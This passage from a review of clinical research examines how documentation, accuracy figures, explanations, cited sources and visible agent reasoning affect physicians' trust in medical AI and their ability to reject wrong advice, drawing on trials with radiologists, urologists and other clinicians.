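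| Yes | Yes | Worse with red | 88% |
| No | Yes | Similar | 56% |
| No | Yes | Worse with red | 72% |
| No | No | Similar | 72% |
| No | No | Worse with blue | 31% |

Hussain and colleagues interpret this as a sign of automation bias. That may be too harsh, because a trial gives an average for many patients, and a doctor could sensibly prefer a good prediction for the patient in front of her. The screen also encouraged this preference by labelling the trial's results "Population Level" and the model's "Patient Level". The data were invented, so neither treatment was correct, and nobody can calculate how often the physicians followed wrong advice. But they clearly relied on the model without first finding out whether it was accurate.

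Physicians' confidence and their ratings of the model's reliability generally rose when they learned from the documentation that its training data included patients like theirs, and fell when they learned that it didn't. The documentation had less effect on their treatment choices. In one version with no similar patients in the training data, 23 of the 32 physicians had switched to the blue treatment because of the model. The disclosure lowered their confidence, but only three physicians changed treatment again. In another version, where the model's predictions on survival and side effects favored different treatments, nine changed. A warning may have more influence when the decision is already close.

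Keeping to blue was not necessarily a mistake, since the patient wouldn't have qualified for the trial either. But interviews with six of the physicians suggest that some of them discounted the warning because the same text reported that the model performed well on outside data. One physician regarded the lack of similar patients as "a disclaimer and not a big deal", and another made much the same argument. This is a poor reason to discount the warning, because good average performance is weak evidence of how well the model works for a kind of patient rare in its data, just as a dosing tool's 92% figure is weak evidence of how well it works for patients with kidney disease.

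The physician who dismissed the disclaimer also said, "It gives me more confidence because it's being honest about it." It is reasonable to trust a company more for being honest, but here the honesty raised the physician's trust in a prediction that the disclosure gave reason to doubt.

The results of the fourth stage affected ratings similarly. Ratings rose when the model reproduced the trial's findings and fell when it failed, but the changes were statistically significant in only one of the three versions. When Hussain and colleagues asked the physicians to describe this test in their own words, 20 of the 32 were unsure or got it wrong. They weren't asked to explain the simpler information about training data, so they may have understood that. Doctors also act sensibly on many laboratory tests whose chemistry they couldn't explain. But a physician who responds only to the word "successful"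 can't tell a demanding test from a weak one.

Of the physicians invited, 11% took part. All 32 were under 40, and 29 were still in training. They had to pick a treatment each time, whereas on a ward they could have asked a colleague. Everyone saw the predictions before the documentation, so the experiment didn't test whether the opposite order would have made them more careful. Hussain and colleagues suggest that designers try making clinicians review a model's quality before they see its predictions.

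### Overall accuracy and accuracy on similar cases

A single accuracy figure is the shortest form of documentation. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such a figure improves decisions. The 272 participants were American adults recruited online, and the task was not medical. They had to guess from details such as age, job and education whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year. After ten practice cases, each participant judged 40 people for a bonus and learned after every answer whether they were right. The AI was right in 32 of these 40 cases.

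| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's advice | 79.0% |
| The advice and the AI's overall accuracy (80%) | 79.6% |
| The advice, the overall accuracy and the AI's accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |
| The advice and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |

Someone who followed the AI every time would have scored 80%. Participants who knew only its overall accuracy did about as well as that, and not significantly better than people with no AI at all. The groups with information about the particular case did do significantly better than people with no AI. (Experiments with clinicians have tested confidence displays more directly.)

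Knowing the AI's overall accuracy, 80%, did change people's behaviour. They had about 32% higher odds of following the AI when it was right, and 33% higher odds when it was wrong, than people who saw only the advice, although the second estimate was not statistically significant. The figure seems to have made people more likely to follow the AI in general, without helping them tell good advice from bad. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that this pattern can look like an improvement whenever an AI is usually right.

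Behzad and colleagues produced the figures for similar people by training a second, simpler program to predict where the AI would make mistakes. The program sorted people into groups by their characteristics, and the participant saw how often the AI had been right about the relevant group, for example 82.5% of the time. This is in effect a disaggregated evaluation shown at the moment of decision. In the imaginary hospital, the dosing tool would display its 70% accuracy next to any dose for a patient with kidney disease, so the doctor wouldn't need to remember a table in a model report.

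Such a figure can also mislead, because the tool can be wrong about a patient even when it does well for similar people. The researchers chose cases so that half of the AI's errors came with a high accuracy figure. Participants who saw the accuracy for similar people were less likely than the advice-only group to follow the AI's errors when the figure was low, but more likely to follow them when it was high.

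The advantage of the similar-case figure over the overall one could also easily be due to chance, because the two groups' scores differ by only 1.9 percentage points and each group had only about 50 people. The researchers also recruited the group without an AI separately, instead of assigning people to it at random.

*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), by the same researchers and a colleague at a Los Angeles hospital, uses this experiment to recommend designs for physicians. Its abstract does not mention that the participants were members of the public guessing incomes. It also says information about similar cases was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. That is hard to reconcile with the original finding that this information made people more likely to follow such errors than advice alone did. The experiment is no evidence that showing similar-case accuracy works on physicians,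 though the idea is promising for hospitals.

The participants with better scores didn't report understanding the AI any better, so the 2026 paper infers that people learn when to trust a system through exposure to it. Physicians may not learn this so easily. In the experiments in *Doctors vs. algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), an AI system had supposedly sorted patients into two types, but a medicine worked equally well for both. Physicians generally trusted the classification and struggled to learn from the results. When the medicine did nothing for anyone, they failed to notice. Patients' outcomes are also slower and more ambiguous than the instant marks in the income task, so a doctor could use a flawed tool for years without getting clear feedback.

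### What clinicians want to know

Documentation may have little effect partly because it doesn't focus on what clinicians want to know. Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The experts emphasised a system's technical characteristics and performance measures. The clinicians wanted to know how to use an output within their existing work and how to act on it, and their needs varied with their role and setting. Some learned about a system by experimenting with it. A model card written by these experts would probably contain many figures but too little advice on what to do when a doctor disagrees with the tool's output.

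Other clinicians do ask for figures. In *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage Program*, one doctor wanted the same evidence as for any other medical test, including the tool's sensitivity (the share of abnormal X-rays it flags), its specificity (the share of normal ones it clears) and the standard it was compared against. Another, who had attended a briefing on the tool, said its high sensitivity reassured her that an X-ray reported as normal probably was normal.

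Her reasoning is sound for her own patients, but it depends on how common abnormal X-rays are among them, as well as on the tool's sensitivity. Suppose a tool has a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 90%. Among 1,000 X-rays from a primary care clinic, 50 might be abnormal. The tool misses two of these and clears 855 of the 950 normal ones, so about one cleared X-ray in 430 is abnormal. If 500 of 1,000 X-rays at a specialist chest clinic are abnormal, the same tool misses 20 of them and clears 450 normal ones, so about one cleared X-ray in 24 is abnormal. A label that gave only the sensitivity and specificity would leave each doctor to work this out, so it would be more useful to state how often the tool's "normal" results are wrong in the doctor's own clinic.

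Benchmark scores also may not measure anything that clinicians value. For *Do I Trust the AI?*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prepared nine clinical cases from different specialties. Physicians and language models wrote analyses of the cases, covering what to ask the patient, the diagnosis and the principles of treatment. Another 37 physicians scored and ranked the analyses, and the researchers combined these judgments into a measure of each model's perceived capability.

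The physicians generally judged models with higher benchmark scores to be more capable, but with diminishing returns. To use invented numbers, a rise from 60 to 70 might make a model look much better, while a rise from 80 to 90 might make it look only slightly better. Perhaps the extra points reflect skills that matter more in exams than in clinics, or perhaps physicians have trouble distinguishing a very good analysis from a good one. A hospital that chooses between two leading models based on a small gap in scores shouldn't expect its doctors to notice the difference. The experiment measured the physicians' opinions of written analyses, so it can't show whether publishing a benchmark score would change their trust or decisions.

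### Should trust rest on validation or on reasons?

These findings bear on an older dispute over whether clinicians should trust a medical AI because careful tests have shown that it works, or whether they also need reasons they can examine for themselves.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that it would be a mistake to prefer a less accurate system because it is easier to explain. Doctors often use treatments before anyone knows why they work, as they did with aspirin. Theories about mechanisms have also led doctors to adopt treatments that turned out to be useless or harmful, which is one reason medicine relies on trials. London concludes that hospitals should demand good evidence that a system is accurate and reliable at a specific task, and use it only for that task.

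Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam added a more practical objection in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021). A heat map on a chest X-ray can show which area most influenced a program, but not what the program detected there. The doctor has to work that out herself, and she may assume that the program noticed what she would have noticed. They think explanations can help developers audit a system, but current methods can't reassure a doctor about an individual decision, so they also give priority to thorough validation.

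The best-known argument for showing a model's reasons comes from a program that predicted which patients with pneumonia were likely to die. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described how a readable version of the model revealed that it rated people with asthma as low-risk. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had given these patients intensive care and so fewer of them died. Learning it would have improved the model's score on past records, but a hospital that sent such patients home on the model's advice might have killed some of them. Any doctor who saw the rule would have objected. Defenders of validation can fairly reply that the test should have measured the results of acting on the predictions, not their accuracy under existing care, but somebody had to see the rule to realise this.

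*Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (2026) argues more broadly that trust requires reasons as well as accuracy. Patients have to trust their physician's use of an AI, and the physician has to decide whether to trust its output. On this view, an explanation must be faithful and also suit the needs of the doctor or patient who receives it.

Surveys of clinicians offer some support to each side. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, 79% of acute-care clinicians agreed that understanding how an AI produces its outputs increases trust. But *Towards HCXAI*, by Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez, found that health professionals ranked clinical validation and algorithmic bias above explainability as factors in trust. The 41 questionnaire respondents and six interviewees still wanted explanations to support their own reasoning.

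It is easy to read too much into questionnaire ratings, because respondents have no patient to treat and no wrong advice to catch. In *ROECSG report*, a survey of 80 people in radiation oncology, trust had almost the same correlation with self-rated understanding (0.51) as with time saved (0.57), and the difference was not statistically significant. The report still concludes that trust comes from practical usefulness and not from technical understanding.

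Surveys can't settle the dispute, because what raises clinicians' trust may not be what should raise it. The experiments are more informative. Hussain and colleagues found that most doctors switched treatments before they saw any validation, and that most couldn't describe the most sophisticated test. These results count against expecting individual doctors to appraise the validation themselves. London's position doesn't require them to, because a hospital committee or a regulator can do it, just as doctors rely on others to check the trials behind a drug. The Dutch clinicians already left much of the responsibility for trust to institutions, but they reported little legal or organisational support for dealing with uncertainty or errors.

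Clinicians can also help validate a tool without reading reports about it. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, clinicians who treat HIV wanted to know why a tool had flagged a patient as high-risk, which supports giving explanations. But they also expected to trust the tool gradually, as they used it alongside their own judgment. If they recorded where they disagreed with the tool and which judgment proved right, they would have a local test of it. The physicians in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues struggled to learn from experience, so a written record would be safer than a general impression.

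People who want models to give reasons are right that even if excellent validation shows a tool is right 92% of the time, a doctor cannot tell from that figure which eight answers in a hundred to reject. Accuracy figures for similar cases narrow the search, even without an explanation of how the model works. She can learn from these figures to be careful with a patient who has kidney disease, but not whether today's dose is too high. To judge the dose, she needs something about this answer that she can check, such as the blood result or the guideline behind it.

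## Do explanations and sources raise clinicians' trust?

Explanations and cited sources can give a doctor something to check in a model's answer. Most studies of how they affect clinicians have measured trust, usually by asking clinicians to rate it. For *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024) screened 778 papers and found ten in which practising clinicians judged an AI that explained its outputs.

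| Participants | Subject | Measure of trust | Effect of explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 295 physicians in Taiwan | Medical images | Five-point scale | More trust |
| 86 radiographers | X-rays and other images | Ten-point scale | More trust |
| 31 pathologists and related professionals | Tissue images | Seven-point scale, interviews | More trust |
| 10 physicians | Brain tumours | Five-point scale | More trust |
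| Clinicians, number not given | Antibiotic resistance | Clinicians' own accounts | More trust |
| 223 physicians | X-rays | Seven-point scale | None |
| 13 radiologists | Knee images | Six-point confidence scale | None |
| 2 physicians | Breast cancer | Score combining impression and confidence | None |
| 41 physicians and pharmacists | Chemotherapy | Five-point scale, interviews | Varied |
| 24 physicians and pharmacists | Cancer treatment | Interviews | Varied |

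Five studies found that explanations raised clinicians' trust, three found no effect, and two found that the effect depended on factors such as the form of the explanation. This count gives the study of two physicians the same weight as the survey of 295. Rosenbacke and colleagues judged the risk of bias to be moderate or moderate to high in all ten studies.

Some of the ten studies didn't properly test the effect of adding an explanation. In the Taiwanese survey, physicians who found an AI's results more explainable were also more inclined to trust it, but physicians who like AI may simply rate both its explainability and their trust in it highly. The knee study used the radiologists' confidence as a substitute for trust.

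The study of 223 physicians is more informative. The participants saw X-rays with and without marks that explained the advice. Non-radiologists made more accurate diagnoses with the marks, while radiologists showed no significant gain. The marks had little or no effect on trust in either group, so a researcher who measured only trust would have missed the benefit to non-radiologists.

The interviews about cancer treatment suggest why explanations sometimes fail. Some physicians and pharmacists skipped them because the explanations were long, repetitive or irrelevant to the case, or because reading them delayed the decision. Others misunderstood them, or read them only to confirm what they already thought.

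Rosenbacke and colleagues ended their search on 23 March 2023, less than four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so their review is a poor guide to language models.

### Medical images and the melanoma study

A newer review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026), covers many more studies, though only of medical images. The reviewers searched up to November 2025 and found 51 studies in which health professionals evaluated an AI's explanations. Of 33 assessments of trust, 24 showed an increase.

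That is a larger share than in the earlier review, but Ud Din and colleagues call the research "methodologically fragile". They treat any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias, because one person's opinion can influence the result too much. Only 12 of the 51 studies appeared in journals mainly for practising clinicians.

The effect may depend on the kind of explanation. Feature attribution, such as a heat map that highlights part of a scan, often improved clinicians' impressions of an AI, but its effect on their decisions was less clear. In several studies, explanations based on similar cases or medical concepts were associated with improvements in both impressions and objective measures. The studies differed in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

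Heat maps also don't show what a program detected in the highlighted area, a weakness that Ghassemi and colleagues described. On a picture of a mole, that area might contain a ruler or a surgeon's pen mark as well as an irregular patch of colour. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) built a program to avoid this problem. It names the features it finds, in terms that dermatologists use, and shows where they are.

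Dermatologists diagnosed images of moles and melanomas first alone, then with the AI's diagnosis, and finally with its explanation as well. Their trust in the AI and their confidence in their own diagnoses were significantly higher with the explanation than with only the AI's diagnosis.

The middle phase separates the effect of the explanation from the effect of having an AI at all. But the explanations always came last, after the dermatologists had already worked with the AI, so some of the extra trust could have come from familiarity. Researchers could test this by giving a randomly chosen half of the participants the explanations first.

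### What clinicians find convincing

Clinicians seem to prefer explanations in clinical terms. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations*, 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery made decisions about fictional cases, then saw a program's advice and decided again. They accepted the advice more readily when it came with a clinical explanation than when it came alone or with only the attribution scores from SHAP. For example, a surgeon might see from a SHAP score that haemoglobin contributed 0.31 to the result, but learn from a clinical explanation that the patient is anaemic and that the operation often causes heavy bleeding.

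Other formats can raise trust too. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* compared attribution, counterfactuals and simple rules as explanations for a program that predicts which patients will deteriorate. With each, clinicians reported trusting the program more and understanding it better. Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians for *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, and 88% agreed that an AI should explain its diagnosis. The physicians gave the best ratings to a written report combined with a box drawn around the abnormality, but half of them also trusted false diagnoses.

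An explanation can also convince clinicians because it agrees with what they already believe. In interviews for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, a senior doctor who worked with newborns preferred one kind of explanation because "it fits with my ground truth". Another senior doctor said that a plausible explanation would make them think again, which is the more useful reaction when the doctor is wrong. If clinicians trust only explanations that match their first impression, an AI will mostly reassure them when they are already right or when they and the AI have made the same mistake.

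In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) watched clinical psychologists at a Danish online clinic try a program on invented patient records. The program used questionnaire answers to estimate which of four treatments suited a patient: those for depression, panic disorder, social phobia or a specific phobia. The psychologists first tried to make sense of its predictions, then considered what could go wrong, and then decided whether to rely on it and for what.

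Three features helped. Charts showed how uncertain the program was, which suited psychologists who expect diagnoses to be ambiguous. The program also listed evidence for and against each prediction, and showed some of it as totals similar to the questionnaire scores the psychologists already used. But they would trust the program only for low-risk work, such as screening patients before an interview, and only with safeguards such as an alert for suicide risk. They also wanted continuing evidence of how well it performed.

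Some influences on trust have little to do with whether an answer is right. In *Social signals dominate clinician trust in medical AI* (Ríos-Díaz, 2026), 275 Spanish health professionals rated fictional AI systems. Explainability affected their trust about six times as much as stated accuracy did (0.63 against 0.10), and a familiar interface affected it slightly more than explainability (0.71).

### Checking claims against guidelines

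Most of the studies so far concern programs with a narrow task and a fixed type of output. A language model can write a whole treatment plan, and a doctor may trust only some of its statements. Atomic fact-checking, which splits an answer into single claims and checks each one against guidelines, suits this kind of output.

In May 2026, Adams and colleagues published a randomised trial comparing atomic fact-checking with more traditional ways of making an AI's treatment recommendations transparent. According to OpenTrain AI, 356 clinicians gave 7,476 ratings of trust. Atomic fact-checking raised the proportion of clinicians who expressed trust from 26.9% to 66.5%. The traditional methods also raised trust, but by less.

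The trial expresses these effects as Cohen's $d$, which is the difference between two average ratings divided by the standard deviation $s$, a measure of how widely individual ratings vary:

$$
d=\frac{\bar x_{\text{with explanation}}-\bar x_{\text{baseline}}}{s}.
$$

If the ratings follow a bell curve, $d$ also indicates how the average rating with an explanation compares with individual ratings at baseline.

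| Method | Cohen's $d$ | Share of baseline ratings below the new average |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional, smallest effect | 0.25 | 60% |
| Traditional, largest effect | 0.50 | 69% |
| Atomic fact-checking | 0.94 | 83% |

An effect of 0.94 is very large for a change in how a system presents its reasons. The trial is also far bigger than most earlier studies, and random assignment makes it unlikely that the clinicians who saw atomic fact-checking were more trusting to begin with.

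Whether the extra trust is good for patients depends on which recommendations received it, which the overall rise in trust does not measure. Suppose clinicians trust 66.5% of a set of recommendations. If 90% of the set is right, every recommendation they trust could be right. If only half is right, at least 16.5% of the set is both wrong and trusted.

In tests by Vladika and colleagues, atomic fact-checking missed half of the hallucinations. Doctors would be right to trust the checked recommendations more, but they might also read them less carefully because a program had already checked them. But doctors who open the links to guidelines can more easily find the mistakes that the program missed.

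### UroBot and its sources

*Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2026) tested a simpler aid, a link to the relevant page of the source. The researchers built UroBot, a urology chatbot that uses retrieval-augmented generation. It puts references next to its statements and previews the source text, so a doctor can read the relevant passage without searching for it.

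Thirty urologists compared UroBot with ChatGPT on ten cases of urological cancer. They judged whether each recommendation was correct and whether they could verify its sources, and said which system they preferred.

| | UroBot | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations | 73% | 50% |
| Source attribution | 74% | 30% |
| Verifiable sources | 84% | 35% |

The urologists consistently preferred UroBot for accuracy, ease of verifying its sources and trust. UroBot's references matched the guidelines down to the subsection and page. Of ChatGPT's citations, 28% were outdated or referred to something that didn't exist, and 83% did not identify a specific section. Without a section, a urologist may have to search an entire long guideline to check one dose.

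The researchers attribute the higher trust to these better citations. But UroBot also gave correct recommendations much more often, which alone gave urologists good reason to trust it more. Retrieval-augmented generation changes the answers as well as adding references, so comparing two chatbots can't separate the two effects. To isolate the effect of the sources, researchers would have to show two groups of urologists the same UroBot answers and hide the references from one group.

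This doesn't matter much to a hospital choosing between the two chatbots, since UroBot did better on every measure. It matters more to a hospital that already has an accurate chatbot and wants to know whether adding references would change how its doctors use it. The trial also had only ten cases, which the researchers acknowledge may not represent the whole field.

### Agents that show their work

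An agentic system decides when to use tools such as a web search, a medical calculator or a program that examines images. If it shows these steps, a doctor can see more than the model's own account of its reasoning, which may misrepresent how the model reached its answer. For example, the doctor can look up a search result that the system displays.

*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 24-year-old woman with a racing heart and poorly controlled asthma. Without tools, OpenAI's o3 recommended adenosine, the usual first treatment. With tools, o3 also began with adenosine, but then identified her asthma as a possible problem in its reasoning. It searched the guidelines, found that adenosine could dangerously narrow her airways, and switched to verapamil, the correct answer. A doctor could see the change and the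 guideline that led to it.

Yan and colleagues collected 315 such cases, all with images, from sources that included medical exams and textbooks. Half were about diagnosis, and the rest were about treatments and laboratory tests. Three American physicians compared the reasoning of o3 with and without tools. They judged the reasoning with tools more trustworthy in 84% of all cases and 90% of treatment cases. They rejected it in the other 16%, but didn't necessarily prefer the reasoning without tools.

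The researchers used the physicians' notes and the records of tool use to identify the main reason for each judgement.

| Why physicians trusted the reasoning | Cases | Why they rejected it | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| It cited literature or guidelines | 119 | It went in circles or was too long | 21 |
| It pointed to the relevant part of an image | 69 | It misapplied the evidence it found | 15 |
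| It corrected itself | 66 | It misread or overlooked something in an image | 10 |
| It used a medical calculator | 11 | It left contradictions between tools unresolved | 4 |

Citations were the most common reason for trust, as the UroBot researchers would expect. But in 15 cases, the model found relevant literature and applied it wrongly, and the physicians noticed. The most common reason for rejection was reasoning that was tedious to read, like the long explanations that clinicians skipped in the earlier interviews.

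The physicians also ranked the final answers of three systems by how willing they would be to adopt them. The third system was GPT-4o, an older model that answered without showing any reasoning.

| System | Ranked first | Ranked second | Ranked third |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 with tools | 154 | 101 | 60 |
| o3 without tools | 101 | 117 | 97 |
| GPT-4o | 60 | 97 | 158 |

When physicians trusted the reasoning, they often trusted the answer too, but not always. In 112 of the 265 cases in which they preferred the reasoning with tools, they ranked another system's answer first.

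Yan and colleagues call these rankings "behavioral trust", but the physicians only stated a preference. They did not treat anyone or change a decision of their own. They also had to rank one answer first even when all three were bad. With tools, o3 was right in only 34.9% of cases, although it could name up to five answers each time. Physicians ranked 49 of its wrong answers first, along with 67 wrong answers from o3 without tools, so the top answer was wrong in at least 116 of the 315 cases. Yan and colleagues count these as over-reliance, but a physician who picks the least bad of three answers hasn't necessarily relied on it.

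The measure of the opposite error, distrusting right answers, has a similar problem. Yan and colleagues report that physicians distrusted 52.9% of the right answers from o3 without tools, but they counted an answer as distrusted if it was ranked second or third. If both versions of o3 were right, only one could come first, and the other may have come second because it was slightly less well written.

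As with UroBot, the more trusted system was also the more accurate one. Going by the published error rates, o3 was right in about 35% of cases with tools and 22% without them, so some of the preference for the version with tools probably reflects the quality of its answers rather than the visible steps. The physicians weren't told which model had produced which reasoning, but a list of searches and calculations would have been an obvious clue. Only three physicians judged the 315 cases, so the results reflect the tastes of three people.

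Yan and colleagues used o3 because it showed its tool use in detail, whereas newer models such as GPT-5 hid many of these steps. A hospital that wants its doctors to see the steps will therefore have to check what a product displays as well as what its model can do.

### What patients want

Patients and physicians may want different kinds of explanations. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a study published in November that used clinical scenarios to compare physicians with people who stood in for patients. Both groups valued explanations of causes and mechanisms, but the stand-ins were significantly more satisfied than the physicians with counterfactuals, which describe what would have led to a different result.

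A counterfactual describes what would change a program's output, which may not be what would improve the patient's health. Counterfactuals may appeal to patients because they seem to suggest what to do. If a man learns that a program would rate his risk of a heart attack lower if his blood pressure were lower, he has a reason to take his tablets. But suppose the program has learned that people who take a certain heart drug have more heart attacks, because doctors prescribe it to people who are already ill. It might be true that his rating would fall if he weren't taking the drug, but his real risk could rise if he stopped.

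Patients are less likely than doctors to spot this kind of mistake. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which fluent explanations could persuade people of wrong diagnoses, though the effect weakened sharply with clinical training. Patients' satisfaction with an explanation is a poor guide to whether it helped them understand their illness, even though it is a good guide to whether they found it clear.

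Patients also don't always prefer what they trust most. In *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, people considered a doctor who worked alone, one who used a conventional risk score and one who used AI. They trusted the doctor alone most and the doctor with AI least. But they preferred decisions based on the risk score, and more often said they would act on the doctor's recommendation when it came with a risk score than with AI.

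### What a trust rating can show

Trust ratings can help a hospital predict whether clinicians will accept a new tool. In the study of blood products, clinicians who reported more trust also tended to accept more of the advice. Doctors may not use a tool they distrust, even if it is accurate, and low ratings can reveal this risk before the hospital buys it. Comments with the ratings can also point to faults that a developer can fix, such as an explanation that takes too long to read.

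Ratings from different studies are hard to compare. Some of the ten studies in the 2024 review used scales with five, six, seven or ten points, while others used interviews or measured confidence instead. Yan and colleagues asked which system a physician trusted more, so even a clearly preferred system might not be trusted enough to use. A single rating also can't show the conditions clinicians attach to their trust, such as a Danish psychologist's willingness to use the program to prepare for an interview but not to judge a suicide risk.

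The wording of the question can also influence the answer. In the pathology study in the 2024 review, 70% of participants agreed that the explanations had increased their trust. People who have just seen an explanation can easily guess what the researchers hope to hear. It is better to compare one group's ratings of the AI with explanations to another group's ratings without them.

Even then, an average rating combines trust in correct advice with trust in incorrect advice. In this invented example, doctors rate their trust in an AI's recommendations from 1 to 7, and the AI is correct 80% of the time.

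| | Trust when the AI is right | Trust when the AI is wrong | Average trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4.5 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| Explanation A | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Explanation B | 5.3 | 2.5 | 4.7 |

Explanation A produces the highest average trust, but doctors who see it trust wrong advice as much as right advice. Explanation B raises average trust only slightly because it makes doctors more suspicious of the 20% of recommendations that are wrong. A hospital should prefer B, but a study that reported only average trust would lead it to choose A. Researchers can avoid this by deliberately including wrong recommendations and reporting trust in those separately.

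## Do explanations help clinicians reject wrong advice?

To find out whether explanations help clinicians reject wrong advice, researchers have to record clinicians' decisions as well as their trust ratings. The answer matters for the FDA's test of independent review, which protects patients only if clinicians reject a recommendation when they see that its basis is faulty.

### What wrong advice does to diagnoses

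In a well-known 2023 study, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help clinicians reject wrong advice from programs that analyse chest X-rays. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged why patients had respiratory failure. The possible causes were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. All the participants saw an AI's ratings of how likely each cause was, and half also saw heat maps of the areas of the X-rays that had most influenced the AI.

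The researchers had deliberately biased some of the models. One rated pneumonia as highly likely in anyone aged 80 or over, and its heat maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. Each participant's series included three biased cases, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024).

Without AI, the clinicians were correct about 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and 4.4 with them. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that biased models lowered accuracy to 61.7%, and that adding heat maps raised it only to 63.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

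These heat maps correctly showed that the model was relying on the wrong part of the image, so a faithful explanation was not enough. A clinician who saw a highlighted collarbone had to work out both that the model was responding to age and that age was a poor reason to diagnose pneumonia. Jabbour blamed the failure on this need for interpretation. Heat maps may add little even when the AI is sound. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI's predictions, and to 88.5% when heat maps were added.

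Wrong advice from a language model can do similar damage, even when doctors have been trained to spot its faults. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes an experiment with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

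Physicians with error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases. Those with flawed recommendations scored 73.3% and put the right diagnosis first in 76.1%. The second group's averages include the three cases without planted errors. If the errors affected only the other three cases, physicians put the right diagnosis first in about 62% of those. The effect on physicians who read the errors may have been larger, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

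All 44 physicians took the course, so the trial can't show whether the course helped. It also didn't compare different kinds of explanation. It does show how much harm there is to prevent. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tests one possible remedy, a behavioural nudge.

### Does step-by-step reasoning help?

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared kinds of explanation. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan. The radiologists typed their own diagnoses instead of choosing from a list. One group worked without AI. The other three saw output from GPT-4, including its mistakes. One of these groups saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, another saw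 a differential diagnosis that listed five possibilities with a short justification for each, and the third saw a chain of thought leading to one diagnosis.

| What radiologists saw | AI's first diagnosis was right | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed a wrong diagnosis that had a wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 30.6% |
| List of five | 65% | 2.5 points (not significant) | 80.0% |
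| Chain of thought | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that visible reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. The last column supports this only when the chain of thought is compared with the list, because radiologists who saw a chain of thought followed wrong diagnoses just as often as those who saw almost no explanation.

Another result suggests that the radiologists weren't checking the reasoning. When the diagnosis was right, they followed it 90.8% of the time if the chain of thought was also right, and 94.0% of the time if the chain of thought was wrong. If they had been checking it, faulty reasoning should have put some of them off. They may have recognised the right diagnosis, which is useful but doesn't require an explanation.

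Some of the 12.2-point gain probably came from better advice. Asking GPT-4 for a chain of thought changed its answers as well as its explanations, and it got 16 of the 20 cases right, compared with 15 when it gave a single diagnosis and 13 when it gave a list. Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this difference in two ways, with conflicting results. The chain of thought kept its advantage in a statistical model that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right. But the advantage disappeared when they kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right in all three formats or wrong in all three. On those cases, radiologists were right 94.0% of the time with a chain of thought and 95.8% with a list.

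Spitzer and colleagues point out that this second analysis leaves out the cases where the AI helped most. It also provides little evidence about wrong advice, because radiologists could hardly have scored around 95% unless the AI was right in most of the remaining cases.

The 80.0% for the list also needs some caution, because GPT-4's first diagnosis was wrong in four to seven cases, depending on the format, so the groups did not all see the same mistakes. The radiologists also gave only one answer per case, with the advice already on the screen, so some of those who agreed with a wrong diagnosis might have made the same mistake alone. The gap between 80% and 30% is still very large, and a questionnaire would not have revealed it, because the three groups found the AI about equally helpful.

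### Lists, and arguments on both sides

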